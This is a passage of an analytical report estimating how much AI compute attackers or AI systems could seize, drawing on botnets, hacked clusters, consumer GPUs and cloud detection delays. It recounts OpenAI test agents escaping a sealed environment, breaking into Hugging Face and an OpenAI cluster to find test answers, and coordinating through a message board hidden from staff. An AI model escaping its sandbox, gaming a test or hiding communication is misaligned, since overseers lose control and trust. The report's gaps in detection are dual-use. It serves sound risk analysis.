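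Research supercomputers are easier to break into, because thousands of scientists at many universities need to log in to them. In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to get into supercomputers in several European countries. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that one group was using academic data centres to mine cryptocurrency. Several centres, including the one that ran Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, shut out all their users while they investigated.

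ARCHER had nearly 5,000 machines but no GPUs, and newer supercomputers are much better suited to AI. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's speed, which together would exceed the high estimate for Ollama and Ray. An ordinary user's stolen login would give access to only part of such a machine, because each project has a limited allowance of computing time, much like a cloud quota, and its jobs wait in a shared queue. An intruder with an administrator's login could get around the allowance.

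### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), published by the US research institute RAND, sets out a widely used scale for the security of AI companies. The scale has five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumes for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
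| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

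RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. An open Ollama server without a password does not reach SL1. The scale does not directly rate the chance of a fleet-level breach, but it suggests that targets differ widely in how well they are secured. The easiest attacks reach machines with little compute, while a hyperscaler's management system is presumably a target for the kinds of attacker in the last two rows.

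The levels concern the theft of weights. For the same level of security, holding a large amount of compute should be harder than stealing a model. A thief can keep using copied weights after leaving the owner's systems, but someone who takes over chips has to stay inside those systems for as long as they use the chips. The owner may also notice that the machines have stopped doing their usual jobs.

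The budgets in the table are also based on human attackers at 2024 prices. An open-weight model has since built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, so the $10,000 that RAND allows for an SL2 attacker would now pay for about ten of them. A browser attack is only one step in an intrusion, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Still, an attacker with a small budget can now do some things that RAND would have expected only from a larger team. The best evidence for this is an accident at OpenAI.

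### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was meant to be sealed, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

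According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face machines that process datasets. They took full control of at least one of these machines and gained administrator-level access to one cluster, although one passage in the report describes this access as read-only. In another cluster, they started a program with broad control over the machine it ran on. They got from the first machine to this kind of access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

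Neither company has reported that the agents took any AI compute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The agents used the machines they had entered to relay messages, collect passwords and copy files, which takes very little processing power. If the 41 machines were ordinary servers, each with a hundredth of the AI compute of an H100, together they would have less than half as much as one H100.

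The agents also used a machine at Modal, a cloud company that rents out GPUs and other servers. One of Modal's customers had left an application open to the internet, and the agents took full control of the container it ran in. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face changed its account to make clear that Modal's own systems were not compromised. The agents did not get from the customer's container into the rest of Modal's fleet, but OpenAI does not describe any attempt to do so, so the case is only weak evidence of how well Modal isolates its customers.

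The closest case to a theft of AI compute appears in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis that outside researchers published in September 2026. The researchers reassembled more than 80,000 attack payloads, such as scripts the agents had tried to run, from pieces the agents had left in public web links. They found that agents had tried to query other language models through Hugging Face's inference service. Successful queries would have been a form of LLMjacking and would not have given the agents control of the chips.

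The agents may have been able to take more compute than they did. They were looking for test answers, and OpenAI was already supplying all the compute they needed. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who found that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder that wanted compute would have behaved differently. The agents started a program in the second cluster, so they could run software there, but neither company has said how many GPUs they could have reached.

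On 19 July a separate group of agents, running on a different unreleased model, got further inside OpenAI itself and gained full administrative control of a cluster in its cloud environment. They read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for security tools, and created new network equipment in the company's cloud account. The cluster ran the software store that the test environment relied on, and OpenAI's report does not mention any training chips in it. Still, the agents had administrative control over part of the internal systems of a company with a huge fleet of chips. An alert about their activity that day led OpenAI to stop the tests.

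The agents' own models ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled throughout the incident, so the company could stop the agents by ending the test runs. It began doing so on 19 July, and on 25 July it shut down all training and inference of the model that had driven most of the attack. To keep running after that, even with a password to a Hugging Face cluster, the agents would have needed a copy of the model's weights on chips outside OpenAI's control, with enough memory to run the model.

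## How much AI work could hijacked consumer devices do?

Home devices greatly outnumber servers, and criminals already control millions of them. Some recent botnets (groups of compromised machines under one party's control) have had more than 10 million devices. But most of those devices were television boxes, cameras and routers, which can do almost no AI work. In a consumer botnet, only the minority of PCs with a good graphics card are useful for AI.

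### The largest botnets

Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes a botnet of over 10 million Android devices with preinstalled malware, many of them internet-connected TVs. Muncaster (2026), in *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*, reports on another botnet of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes, plus some karaoke machines and digital signs. Google blamed the Chinese manufacturer for the malware and said the operation against the botnet's criminal customers had helped cut off control of over 10 million devices.

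In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together these had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026).

All these counts are rough. Akamai (2026), a network company that helped with the March operation, puts Aisuru and Kimwolf at 1 to 4 million devices. Google estimates that NetNut, a network that relays customers' traffic through home devices, has at least 2 million, and warns that such networks are extremely hard to measure. Operators who lose devices also buy capacity from competitors, so adding up the networks would count some devices twice.

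A cheap television box typically has four small processor cores and 1 or 2 gigabytes of memory. At 50 billion operations a second each, 40,000 boxes would match the theoretical speed of one H100, and 10 million would match about 250. Routers and cameras are usually weaker. Some newer boxes have a small AI processor for tasks such as sharpening video. At a trillion operations a second each, 10 million of those would match the theoretical speed of 5,000 H100s, but none would have enough memory to run more than a very small language model.

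Criminals mostly want hijacked consumer devices for their internet connections. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) reports that over 96% of the commands sent to Kimwolf's devices turned them into relays for other people's traffic.

### Botnets of PCs

PC botnets have mostly been smaller, and the biggest counts are old. Ramnit, which police shut down in 2015, had infected an estimated 3.2 million Windows computers, according to ITPro's *Europol shuts down Ramnit botnet that infected 3.2m PCs*. The more recent Qakbot had infected over 700,000, according to Eurojust's *Malware network that infected more than 700.000 victims* (2023). In 2024 the US Justice Department linked the 911 S5 botnet to millions of Windows PCs and 19 million internet addresses, but the addresses had accumulated over about eight years.

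A botnet's total over many years can be far larger than the number of machines its operator controls at any one time. Sality, a PC botnet that first appeared in 2003, had up to a million machines at its peak and more than 11 million addresses over its lifetime, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). When investigators disrupted it in August 2026, it had just over 15,000 machines, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026). Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* cites a later version of that report, which gives more than 33,000.

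Address counts can also be too low, because several PCs can share one connection. In 2013 Microsoft saw nearly 1.3 million addresses from machines infected with the Citadel malware, but counted more than 1.9 million computers when it used other details to tell them apart.

A million PCs is therefore a large botnet by past standards, but not an unprecedented one. Glupteba, which Google disrupted in 2021, had infected about a million Windows computers and used some of them to mine cryptocurrency, according to iTnews' *Google cleans up after Glupteba malware botnet*. Future botnets could be larger because AI systems can now find browser flaws cheaply.

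### What graphics cards do home PCs have?

The best public data come from Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam and surveys its users' hardware every month. In the November 2025 results (Steam, 2025), 67% of machines had at least 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 30% had at least 12, and only 11% had at least 16.

By July 2026 the share of graphics cards with 16 gigabytes or more had jumped to 36%, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026). Gamers are very unlikely to have bought that many new cards in eight months. Part of the rise came from Valve fixing how it detects some AMD cards, and HotHardware suspects a quirk of the survey, because the two most common cards still had 12 and 8 gigabytes.

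*GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) explains that Steam survey results also shift with respondents' countries. *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) reports that the RTX 5070 took a narrow lead over the five-year-old RTX 3060 in November 2026, after the two had tied at 3.78% in October.

The table below combines the November 2025 shares, the last full set used here, with 8-bit speeds rounded from Nvidia's specifications.

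| Card | Memory (gigabytes) | Share of Steam machines | Speed in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1650 | 4 | 2.80% | 0.006 |
| RTX 3060 | 12 | 4.16% | 0.05 |
| RTX 4060 (laptop) | 8 | 4.22% | 0.06 |
| RTX 4060 (desktop) | 8 | 3.96% | 0.06 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 | 2.12% | 0.12 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 0.82% | 0.33 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 0.34% | 0.42 |

The RTX 5070's ordinary 8-bit speed is a quarter of the 988 trillion operations a second that Nvidia advertises, so the card is much slower than the half an H100 that the advertised figure suggests. That figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of them. The GTX 1650 is so slow because it lacks the matrix units that newer cards use for AI. When Club386's *Over a fifth of PC gamers use GPUs with no ray tracing* added up the shares, over a fifth of Steam's users had a card without these units.

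About 47% of the machines in the November 2025 survey had an Nvidia RTX card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. Weighted by each model's share, these cards average about 0.1 H100e each. A few very fast cards raise this average above the figures for the most common cards in the table. AMD cards would add little, since most of those in the survey are much slower at this kind of arithmetic.

Steam's users are gamers, so a random PC is much less likely than a Steam user's to have a usable card. Steam had 132 million monthly users in 2021, the last year for which Valve published a total, and Microsoft counts about 1.4 billion active Windows devices. If 47% of those Steam users have a usable card, they own 62 million cards, equal to 4.4% of Windows devices. Steam has grown since 2021 and some owners of good cards don't use it, so a reasonable range is 5% to 10% of Windows devices.

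At 0.1 H100e each, 62 million cards come to about 6 million H100e, in addition to the 40 million H100e of dedicated AI chips. Gamers own a lot of compute, but it is spread over tens of millions of homes.

### What a million PCs would provide

Suppose that a botnet has a million PCs, 20% have a usable graphics card, each is available for a third of the day, and each card has a twentieth of the computing power of an H100. On this simple estimate, the botnet would provide an average of 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 1/3 × 0.05, or about 3,300 H100 equivalents (H100e).

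With the figures above, the share of usable cards falls from 20% to between 5% and 10%, while the value of each card doubles to 0.1 H100e. The result is 1,700 to 3,300 H100e, and the top of that range happens to match the first estimate. This still assumes that the cards are used for a third of the day. The other 900,000 or more PCs, at a thousandth of an H100 each, would add only about 300 H100e over the same hours.

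The next table starts from the 3,300 and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of PCs | 1 million | 15,000 (Sality in 2026): 50 H100e | 3.2 million (Ramnit): 10,700 H100e |
| Share with a usable card | 10% | 5%: 1,700 H100e | 47% (Steam users): 15,700 H100e |
| Hours available per day | 8 | 2: 830 H100e | 16: 6,700 H100e |
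| Value of each card | 0.1 H100e | 0.05 (RTX 3060): 1,700 H100e | 0.12 (RTX 5070): 4,000 H100e |

The number of hijacked PCs affects the total far more than any other input, and it is also the hardest to predict. Among the factors that could raise the total, whether the victims are gamers ranks second. Better data on graphics card speeds would change the estimate very little.

The starting estimate of 3,300 H100e is about the same as the central estimate for exposed Ollama and Ray servers. It is less than 0.01% of the world stock and about 0.3% of the compute that Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

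The estimate would be far too low if an attacker compromised gaming PCs in particular, for example through a popular game. Ten million gaming PCs with the same mix of graphics cards as Steam's users, on for a third of the day, would average about 157,000 H100e. That is about 13% of Anthropic's total compute, but it would be much harder to use because it would be spread across millions of PCs.

Nothing close to that has happened. In 2013, a program from ESEA, an American gaming league, secretly mined Bitcoin on the graphics cards of its members, about 14,000 of them according to New Jersey's attorney general. The same number of PCs with the cards Steam users have now would together average about 220 H100e. Criminals do seem interested in the idea. Flare's *Mycelium Framework* describes an advertisement for a botnet that would sort infected machines by processor and graphics card for AI work,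 but the advertisement doesn't prove that the botnet exists at any scale.

### Macs and phones

Only 2% of the machines in the Steam survey were Macs, but the survey is a poor guide to how many Macs there are, because few people buy one for games. Almost every recent Mac has a chip that can do some AI work. Apple rates the AI processor in its 2024 M4 chip at 38 trillion operations a second, or about 0.02 H100e, and the one in its 2020 M1 chip at 11 trillion.

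If a typical recent Mac provides 0.01 H100e while it is on, and is on for a third of the day, a million of them would average 3,300 H100e. This figure is probably too high, because people usually run language models on a Mac's graphics cores, which are slower on paper than its AI processor. A Mac is much slower than a good gaming PC, but a botnet of Macs would contain far fewer useless machines.

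Attackers have rarely held Macs in such numbers. The largest known Mac botnet, Flashback, infected about 600,000 in 2012. That many modern Macs would together provide an average of 2,000 H100e. Researchers found the Silver Sparrow malware on about 30,000 Macs in 2021, which would provide about 100 H100e.

The best phones are nearly as fast as a Mac for short bursts. Apple rates the AI processor in the iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations a second, but most phones in use are much slower. A phone has no fan, so it slows down within minutes under heavy load, and it would soon run out of battery unless plugged in. As a rough guess, suppose a typical phone has 0.005 H100e of computing power, is available for a quarter of the day while it charges, and sustains a third of its top speed. A million phones would then average about 400 H100e. Most would have only a few gigabytes of memory to spare.

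### Memory, heat and home connections

Ten RTX 4060s have as much memory as one H100, but that memory is spread across ten homes, and each card can run only a model that fits in its own memory. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) documents useful models that are small enough.

A gaming card does better than its H100e value suggests when it runs a small model for one user, because memory speed matters most in that case. An RTX 3060 does arithmetic about a twentieth as fast as an H100 but reads its memory about a tenth as fast. However, an H100 has room to serve many users at once with the same weights, which makes its advantage much larger. Gaming cards do worse than their H100e value in training, because Nvidia halves their speed in the more precise arithmetic that training normally needs.

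Home PCs are also off for much of the day. If 100,000 of the million PCs have a usable card and each is on for a third of the day, about 33,000 cards are available at an average moment, and a different 33,000 some hours later. A job that runs longer than an evening has to move between machines or start again. About one in six of the usable cards in the Steam survey is in a laptop, which runs much slower on battery and can be closed by its owner at any time. Owners also want their cards for games during part of the eight hours that their PCs are on.

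Heavy use of a home GPU is hard to miss because the fans speed up, the room warms and games stutter. An RTX 3060 draws up to 170 watts and an RTX 5090 up to 575, about as much as a small electric heater on its low setting. Running an RTX 3060 at full power for eight hours a day would add about 40 kilowatt-hours to a month's electricity use. ESEA's members noticed that their cards were under heavy load when no game was running, and the mining stopped after less than three weeks.

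Connections between homes are also slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at around 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) a second. That is plenty for sending finished text, which takes only a few bytes per token. Splitting one model between homes is much harder because they must exchange intermediate results. If the model passes on 5,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a 10,000-token document produces 100 megabytes of these results, which take about 13 seconds to send from one home to the next. Training has to move far more data.

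### Folding@home

The best example of home computers working together at this scale is Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move. According to Epoch AI, it is the largest collaborative computing project to date and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. The peak came in April 2020, when many people joined to help with Covid-19 research.

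A thief would struggle to match the conditions Folding@home had. Its volunteers installed the program themselves, and many left their machines on for it and put up with the heat and the electricity bills.

The number of H100s equivalent to Folding@home's peak depends on the kind of arithmetic. Dividing the peak by the H100's 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second gives about 1,200. But protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, and an H100 does only about 6.7 × 10^13 32-bit operations a second outside its matrix units, so matching Folding@home on those simulations would take about 36,000 H100s.

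For AI work, the answer lies between the two. An RTX card can do eight 8-bit operations in the time it takes to do one 32-bit operation, and many older cards can do four. At those ratios, the volunteers' machines would have equalled roughly 4,900 to 9,700 H100e. The true figure may be higher, because Folding@home measures the work its software actually does, while H100e figures are theoretical peaks. It could also be lower. The project publishes two totals, and 2.43 × 10^18 appears to be the larger one, which counts some graphics-card operations as several because an ordinary processor would need several steps for them.

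Folding@home's work is also easy to divide, because each volunteer's computer receives a separate piece of a simulation and can work on it for hours without exchanging data with the others. Such a network would suit running many copies of a small model, since each copy can handle its own requests, but not training a large model, which requires the machines to keep exchanging updates. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at Folding@home's peak would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4, but this assumes that the network could train a model as fast as it simulated proteins.

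## How long does stolen compute last before it is noticed?

A thief could not count on keeping stolen machines and accounts for a hundred days, although a hundred days of compute at Folding@home's peak would be very valuable. Owners find the intruder, cloud companies close accounts, and rival criminals take over machines. The compute a thief holds at any moment depends as much on how long each machine or account lasts as on how many the thief can get.

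The access lifetime is the time between gaining use of a machine or account and losing it. Once gains and losses balance:

compute held = compute gained per day × average access lifetime in days

Suppose a thief gains 20 cloud accounts a day, each providing 1,000 H100s. If each account lasts a day, the thief holds 20,000 H100s at any time, but if each lasts an hour, the thief holds about 830 (20,000 ÷ 24). These numbers are only illustrative, since very few accounts could provide 1,000 H100s, and there is no record of anyone taking 20 such accounts in a day.

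Mathematicians call this relation Little's law. It also links the number of people in a shop to how many come in each hour and how long they stay.

The average in the formula has to be a mean, but most published figures on intrusions are medians. If nine out of ten stolen accounts last two hours and the tenth lasts 30 days, the median is two hours but the mean is about 74 hours. A thief who seizes 20,000 H100s a day would then hold about 61,500 at a time, but using the median would give only about 1,700. Nearly all of the 61,500 would be in the 10% of accounts that nobody checked for 30 days.

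Attackers also spend part of this time setting up. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes. Copying it to a new machine takes over an hour at 1 gigabit a second, or about seven minutes at 10 gigabits a second. An attacker who keeps an account for only an hour may therefore get little or no work out of a large model.

### Bills and spending alerts

Whoever pays for a cloud account usually sees the spending some hours after it happens. AWS updates the spending data for its budget alerts up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that they may pass their limit before the alert arrives. Customers can also have AWS respond automatically, for example by stopping the account from starting more machines.

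Amazon has a separate tool that looks for unusual spending. It runs about three times a day, but its cost data can be 24 hours old, so AWS says it can take a full day to flag a problem. Until November 2025 the tool was slower because it compared an unfinished day's costs with the totals for complete earlier days. It now compares rolling 24-hour periods (AWS, 2025).

Google can act faster on AI services. In July 2026 it introduced spending caps that cut off a service when the month's cost reaches a limit. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, reports a delay of minutes for AI services. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about 10 minutes for a similar cap on its Gemini models.

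The table below applies these delays to a theft that costs $100,000 a day, the level that the worst LLMjacking cases have passed.

| Control | Delay | Charges during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cap on Gemini use, once spending reaches the cap | About 10 minutes | $700 |
| AWS budget alert | 8–12 hours between updates | $33,000–$50,000 |
| AWS check for unusual spending | Up to 24 hours | Up to $100,000 |
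| Monthly invoice, with no alerts | Up to 30 days | Up to $3 million |

A fast attacker can use a lot of compute within any of these delays. Shivam (2026) cites a case from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat hunting report in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. Muncaster quotes Google as saying that LLMjacking can produce large spikes within hours, whereas cryptojacking uses up resources gradually.

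The same speed makes the theft easier to notice. The largest totals Google reports are about $1 million. Theft costing $100,000 a day would reach that total in ten days, and theft costing $500,000 a day would reach it in two, so it seems that nobody kept up either rate for a month.

A stolen account that the thief uses as heavily as possible probably lasts about ten days at most. One to three days seems a reasonable guess for the average, since most alerts arrive within a day and somebody then has to read them and act. Many owners have no alerts and would take longer.

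Google's spending caps would do little against a thief who rents GPUs. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that customers can cap: two that give access to AI models and two that run customers' programs on demand. A cap blocks new requests to the service, but machines already running stay on and keep adding to the bill. Customers also have to set each cap in advance, for one service in one project, and a company that has never used AI is unlikely to have done so.

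Bills don't show exactly when a theft ended, either. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who deleted every key and then saw charges rise by $200 in 20 minutes. Someone may still have had access, but the charges could equally have been for earlier use, because Google's billing sometimes takes more than a day to show costs.

### Quotas and slowed work

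Owners notice a theft soonest when it disrupts their own work. If a thief uses up an account's quota, an engineer who tries to start a GPU server gets an error at once. If the company runs a chatbot through the same account, the chatbot may start failing within minutes, and customers will complain.

None of this happens if the owner wasn't using AI. For such accounts, the best early sign is that someone has switched on a model service. Sugue reports that Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. A company that followed this advice could catch the thief before the first large charge, but only if a person or program was watching for the change.

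On a company's own servers, slowed or failed jobs alert the owner to the theft, as quota errors do in the cloud. An intruder's large model leaves little GPU memory free, so the owner's next job will probably crash or fail to start. Researchers who share a busy cluster would notice within hours. Theft on a cluster that sits idle between projects could go unnoticed for weeks, although AI chips are now too expensive for many owners to leave idle that long.

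### Power, heat and network traffic

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which is roughly the average consumption of an American home. Data center operators measure power and temperature continuously, so they could notice within minutes that an idle server had started working.

Power readings are less useful for detecting theft on rented servers, because the operator expects a rented server to draw a lot of power and a thief with the customer's login looks like the customer. They are more useful to a company or university with its own cluster, provided that the people who monitor power use know which jobs should be running. On home PCs, ESEA's secret mining program lasted less than three weeks, but its victims were gamers, who pay more attention than most people to what their graphics cards are doing.

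Internet providers and company network teams can see unusual traffic almost immediately, but running a model produces very little. Copying a 500-gigabyte model to a small office would be far more noticeable, though a transfer of that size would be routine in a large data center.

Network monitoring works better against cryptocurrency miners because most of them connect to a "pool" that divides up the work, and security companies keep lists of these pools. It works best against botnets such as Aisuru that flood websites with traffic, since the victims notice at once. A botnet that only ran small models would not alert anyone in this way.

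### What abuse teams see

A company that sells access to a model can examine the requests it receives, so it can notice misuse even when the bill looks normal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including hacking and fraud, that the company's threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The team shared its findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate, so a thief caught on one service could lose access to others.

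It is hard to tell how quickly such teams act. Techzine reports that some campaigns to extract the abilities of Google's models used more than 100 million prompts, and that Google has disabled the affected accounts. Sending 100 million prompts would take 68 days at 17 prompts a second, the rate in Google's case of 500,000 calls in eight hours, or about 17 hours at the rate in CrowdStrike's case. The campaigns may also have used many accounts at once, so each account could have lasted only a short time.

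When a thief rents chips instead, the cloud company's abuse team has to rely on unusual account activity, such as a small retailer suddenly renting dozens of GPU servers.

Cloud companies can also act before a theft begins. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*, Google works with partners to find leaked credentials and notify customers, and it offers settings that disable leaked keys automatically. Such systems miss many leaked keys. Amazon had restricted only 12% of the live user keys in Truffle Security's sample. An unused key costs its owner nothing, so it can stay valid for years, but it can be shut off within a day once a thief starts renting chips with it.

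### Campaigns that last for months

Intruders who do less to attract attention often go undetected for longer. The median time between a break-in and its detection, known as dwell time, rose to 14 days, according to daily.dev's *M-Trends 2026*. That article summarizes Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

The 14-day figure covers intrusions of every kind. Spies try to stay for months, while ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment. Someone running a large model on the victim's GPUs should be noticed sooner than a spy, so 14 days is probably too high an estimate for heavy AI use on a working company's servers. But the figure suggests that an intruder who had not yet started any large jobs would often go unnoticed for about two weeks.

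The Ray campaign is the best evidence of a long theft of computing power. Lumelsky and Elbaz found signs that it began in September 2024, about 14 months before they exposed it in November 2025. The attackers may have held individual machines for far less time, since an attacker who keeps finding new machines can run a campaign for a year even if each machine lasts only a day. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw one remote connection to a compromised cluster that had been open for 22 hours.

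Criminals could easily keep finding Ray clusters to hijack because Ray's developers have never directly fixed the weakness the criminals used. The developers consider it part of the design and say Ray belongs inside a protected network. An owner who removed the criminals' software but left the cluster open to the internet could lose control of it again the same week.

The criminals distributed their software through accounts on the code-hosting websites GitLab and GitHub. GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and by 10 November they were back on GitHub. That account was taken down on 17 November, and they opened another the same day. Neither takedown removed the software from machines the criminals already controlled. In terms of the formula, the takedowns briefly reduced the rate of gain but probably had little effect on the access lifetime.

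Takedowns that reach the infected machines do more damage. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took over the servers that controlled the Qakbot botnet and used them to send infected PCs a program that removed the malware. Qakbot's operators were sending new infected emails by December, but they had to rebuild the botnet almost from nothing. Emotet, another large botnet, took about ten months to return after European and American police seized its servers in January 2021.

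An AI system could probably replace lost machines faster than these gangs did. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face spread from their first machine to several clusters in less than 13 hours, not much longer than the time between AWS budget updates. If attackers can replace machines that quickly, defenders who find each intrusion within a day may still be too slow to keep the total amount of stolen compute down.

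### Who can switch a machine off?

A cloud company can end a theft within minutes of deciding to act, but detecting the theft takes longer. The company can shut down the machine, cancel the login or block the machine's network traffic, and its contract with the customer allows this.

Finding an intruder on a machine in a home or at a small hosting company may not be enough to remove them. In its study of open Ollama servers, SentinelLABS could not classify 16% or 19% of the 175,108 hosts by network type, depending on the method (about 28,000 or 33,000 hosts). Even when researchers can trace a machine to a home or a small hosting company, they often have no contract or legal power that would let them intervene.

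These hosts were open to misuse, though SentinelLABS did not find that all of them had been hijacked. The study shows how long such machines can go without attention. If the scans were daily, the 23,000 persistent hosts were reachable on an average of about 240 of the 293 days, which means their owners left them open for most of a year and nobody made them stop.

Someone can usually act if the problem is serious enough. An internet provider knows which customer is using an IP address and can warn them or cut them off. A court can authorise the police to remove malware remotely, as in the Qakbot case. Such operations take months to prepare, so the authorities save them for large botnets. The Sality malware was still on more than 15,000 PCs in 2026, about 23 years after it first appeared.

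Two or three weeks seems a fair guess for how long heavy GPU use on a home PC lasts on average, based mainly on ESEA. Light use could last for years. Small servers are harder to judge, because the evidence ranges from a single connection that lasted 22 hours to Ollama servers that stayed open for eight months. An average of a few weeks would fit both, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

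Developers can stop a model much more easily on their own hardware. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system connects to every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research infrastructure, and output also stops if the system fails.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem, which can be much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an agent that got out of a training sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been working together for months through a message board that staff did not know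 about. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only its "highest risk workloads" and has since expanded its monitoring.

Control Room would also not help once a model was running on stolen machines elsewhere. OpenAI would have to ask the hardware's owner to stop the model, and how quickly that happened would depend on whether the owner was, for example, a cloud company with staff on duty all night or a family away on holiday.

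### Why AI work is harder to hide than mining

A cryptocurrency miner can make money from almost any machine, even a slow one. The machines don't have to work together, so a little mining on each of many machines pays about as well as a lot on a few. Each machine in the Ray campaign's thousand-machine cluster cost only about $8 a day to rent.

A large model needs several expensive chips at once. In mid-2025, Amazon charged about $1,320 a day for a server with eight H100s, and a company that had not been renting GPUs would probably notice such a charge before long. A company that owns the server probably bought it for a particular job and will want to know why that job is late. The model also has to stay in memory, so if it loses one of the chips that hold its weights, it stops until that part is loaded again.

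This argument is weaker for small models, which can run briefly on a single gaming card, and for companies that already use thousands of GPUs, where the extra cost of one server may look like normal variation. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the Ray criminals had got into A100s, which owners ought to watch most closely. Still, an unnoticed theft of this kind would involve a handful of servers, while an AI that needed thousands of H100s would be taking more than most GPU users have.

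### Why large seizures end sooner

When a single credential leaks, the owner usually just deletes it, disputes the bill with the cloud company and perhaps hires a firm like Mandiant. After a larger theft, security companies publish signs of the attack, cloud companies search all their accounts for those signs, and software makers rush out patches. The biggest cases involve courts and police in several countries.

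Owners may stop using their own machines to be sure of removing intruders, as several European supercomputer centres did in May 2020. OpenAI made a similar choice when it paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, although no one had stolen its compute.

Size and lifetime are therefore linked, so multiplying their averages can greatly overstate the total. Suppose a thief gains 20 accounts a day. Nineteen have 10 H100s each and last ten days, while one has 1,000 H100s and lasts two hours. On average, the thief holds 1,900 H100s from the small accounts and about 83 from the large ones, or about 1,980 in total. Multiplying the 1,190 H100s gained each day by the average account lifetime of 9.5 days gives about 11,300, nearly six times the correct figure. Calculating each group separately, or weighting each account's lifetime by its number of chips, avoids this error.

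Large seizures are also more likely to end all at once. A thief who gets thousands of machines through one software flaw or master password can lose most of them the day the owners fix the flaw or change the password. Until then, the thief could hold far more compute than the long-run average, so the formula describes a steady stream of small thefts better than a single large one.

How quickly people act against a botnet depends on the harm it does as well as the number of machines it infects. BadBox 2.0 reached more than 10 million devices before Google sued its operators, partly because the owner of a television box loses almost nothing when the box relays someone else's traffic. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows PCs from late 2008, alarmed people much sooner. Within a few months, technology companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses had formed a group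 to block the addresses its operators would need to control it. The group largely succeeded, but it could not remove the worm from infected PCs. Microsoft still found Conficker on 1.7 million machines in late 2011, years after they had stopped being much use to the attacker.

A large seizure of AI chips would be closer to Conficker than to BadBox, because the owners would lose something they were paying for or selling. It would also be easier to search for, because five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute and each records which customer is using which server. To recover the same amount of compute from gaming PCs, the authorities would have to reach millions of owners or take over whatever system controlled their machines.

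## Could stolen machines train a frontier model?

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable available, takes more compute than any other single job in AI. The largest 2025 training run whose compute outsiders have been able to estimate was for Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

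### What a frontier run takes

A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the precision that developers have traditionally used for training. At 40% utilisation, the number of chips needed is:

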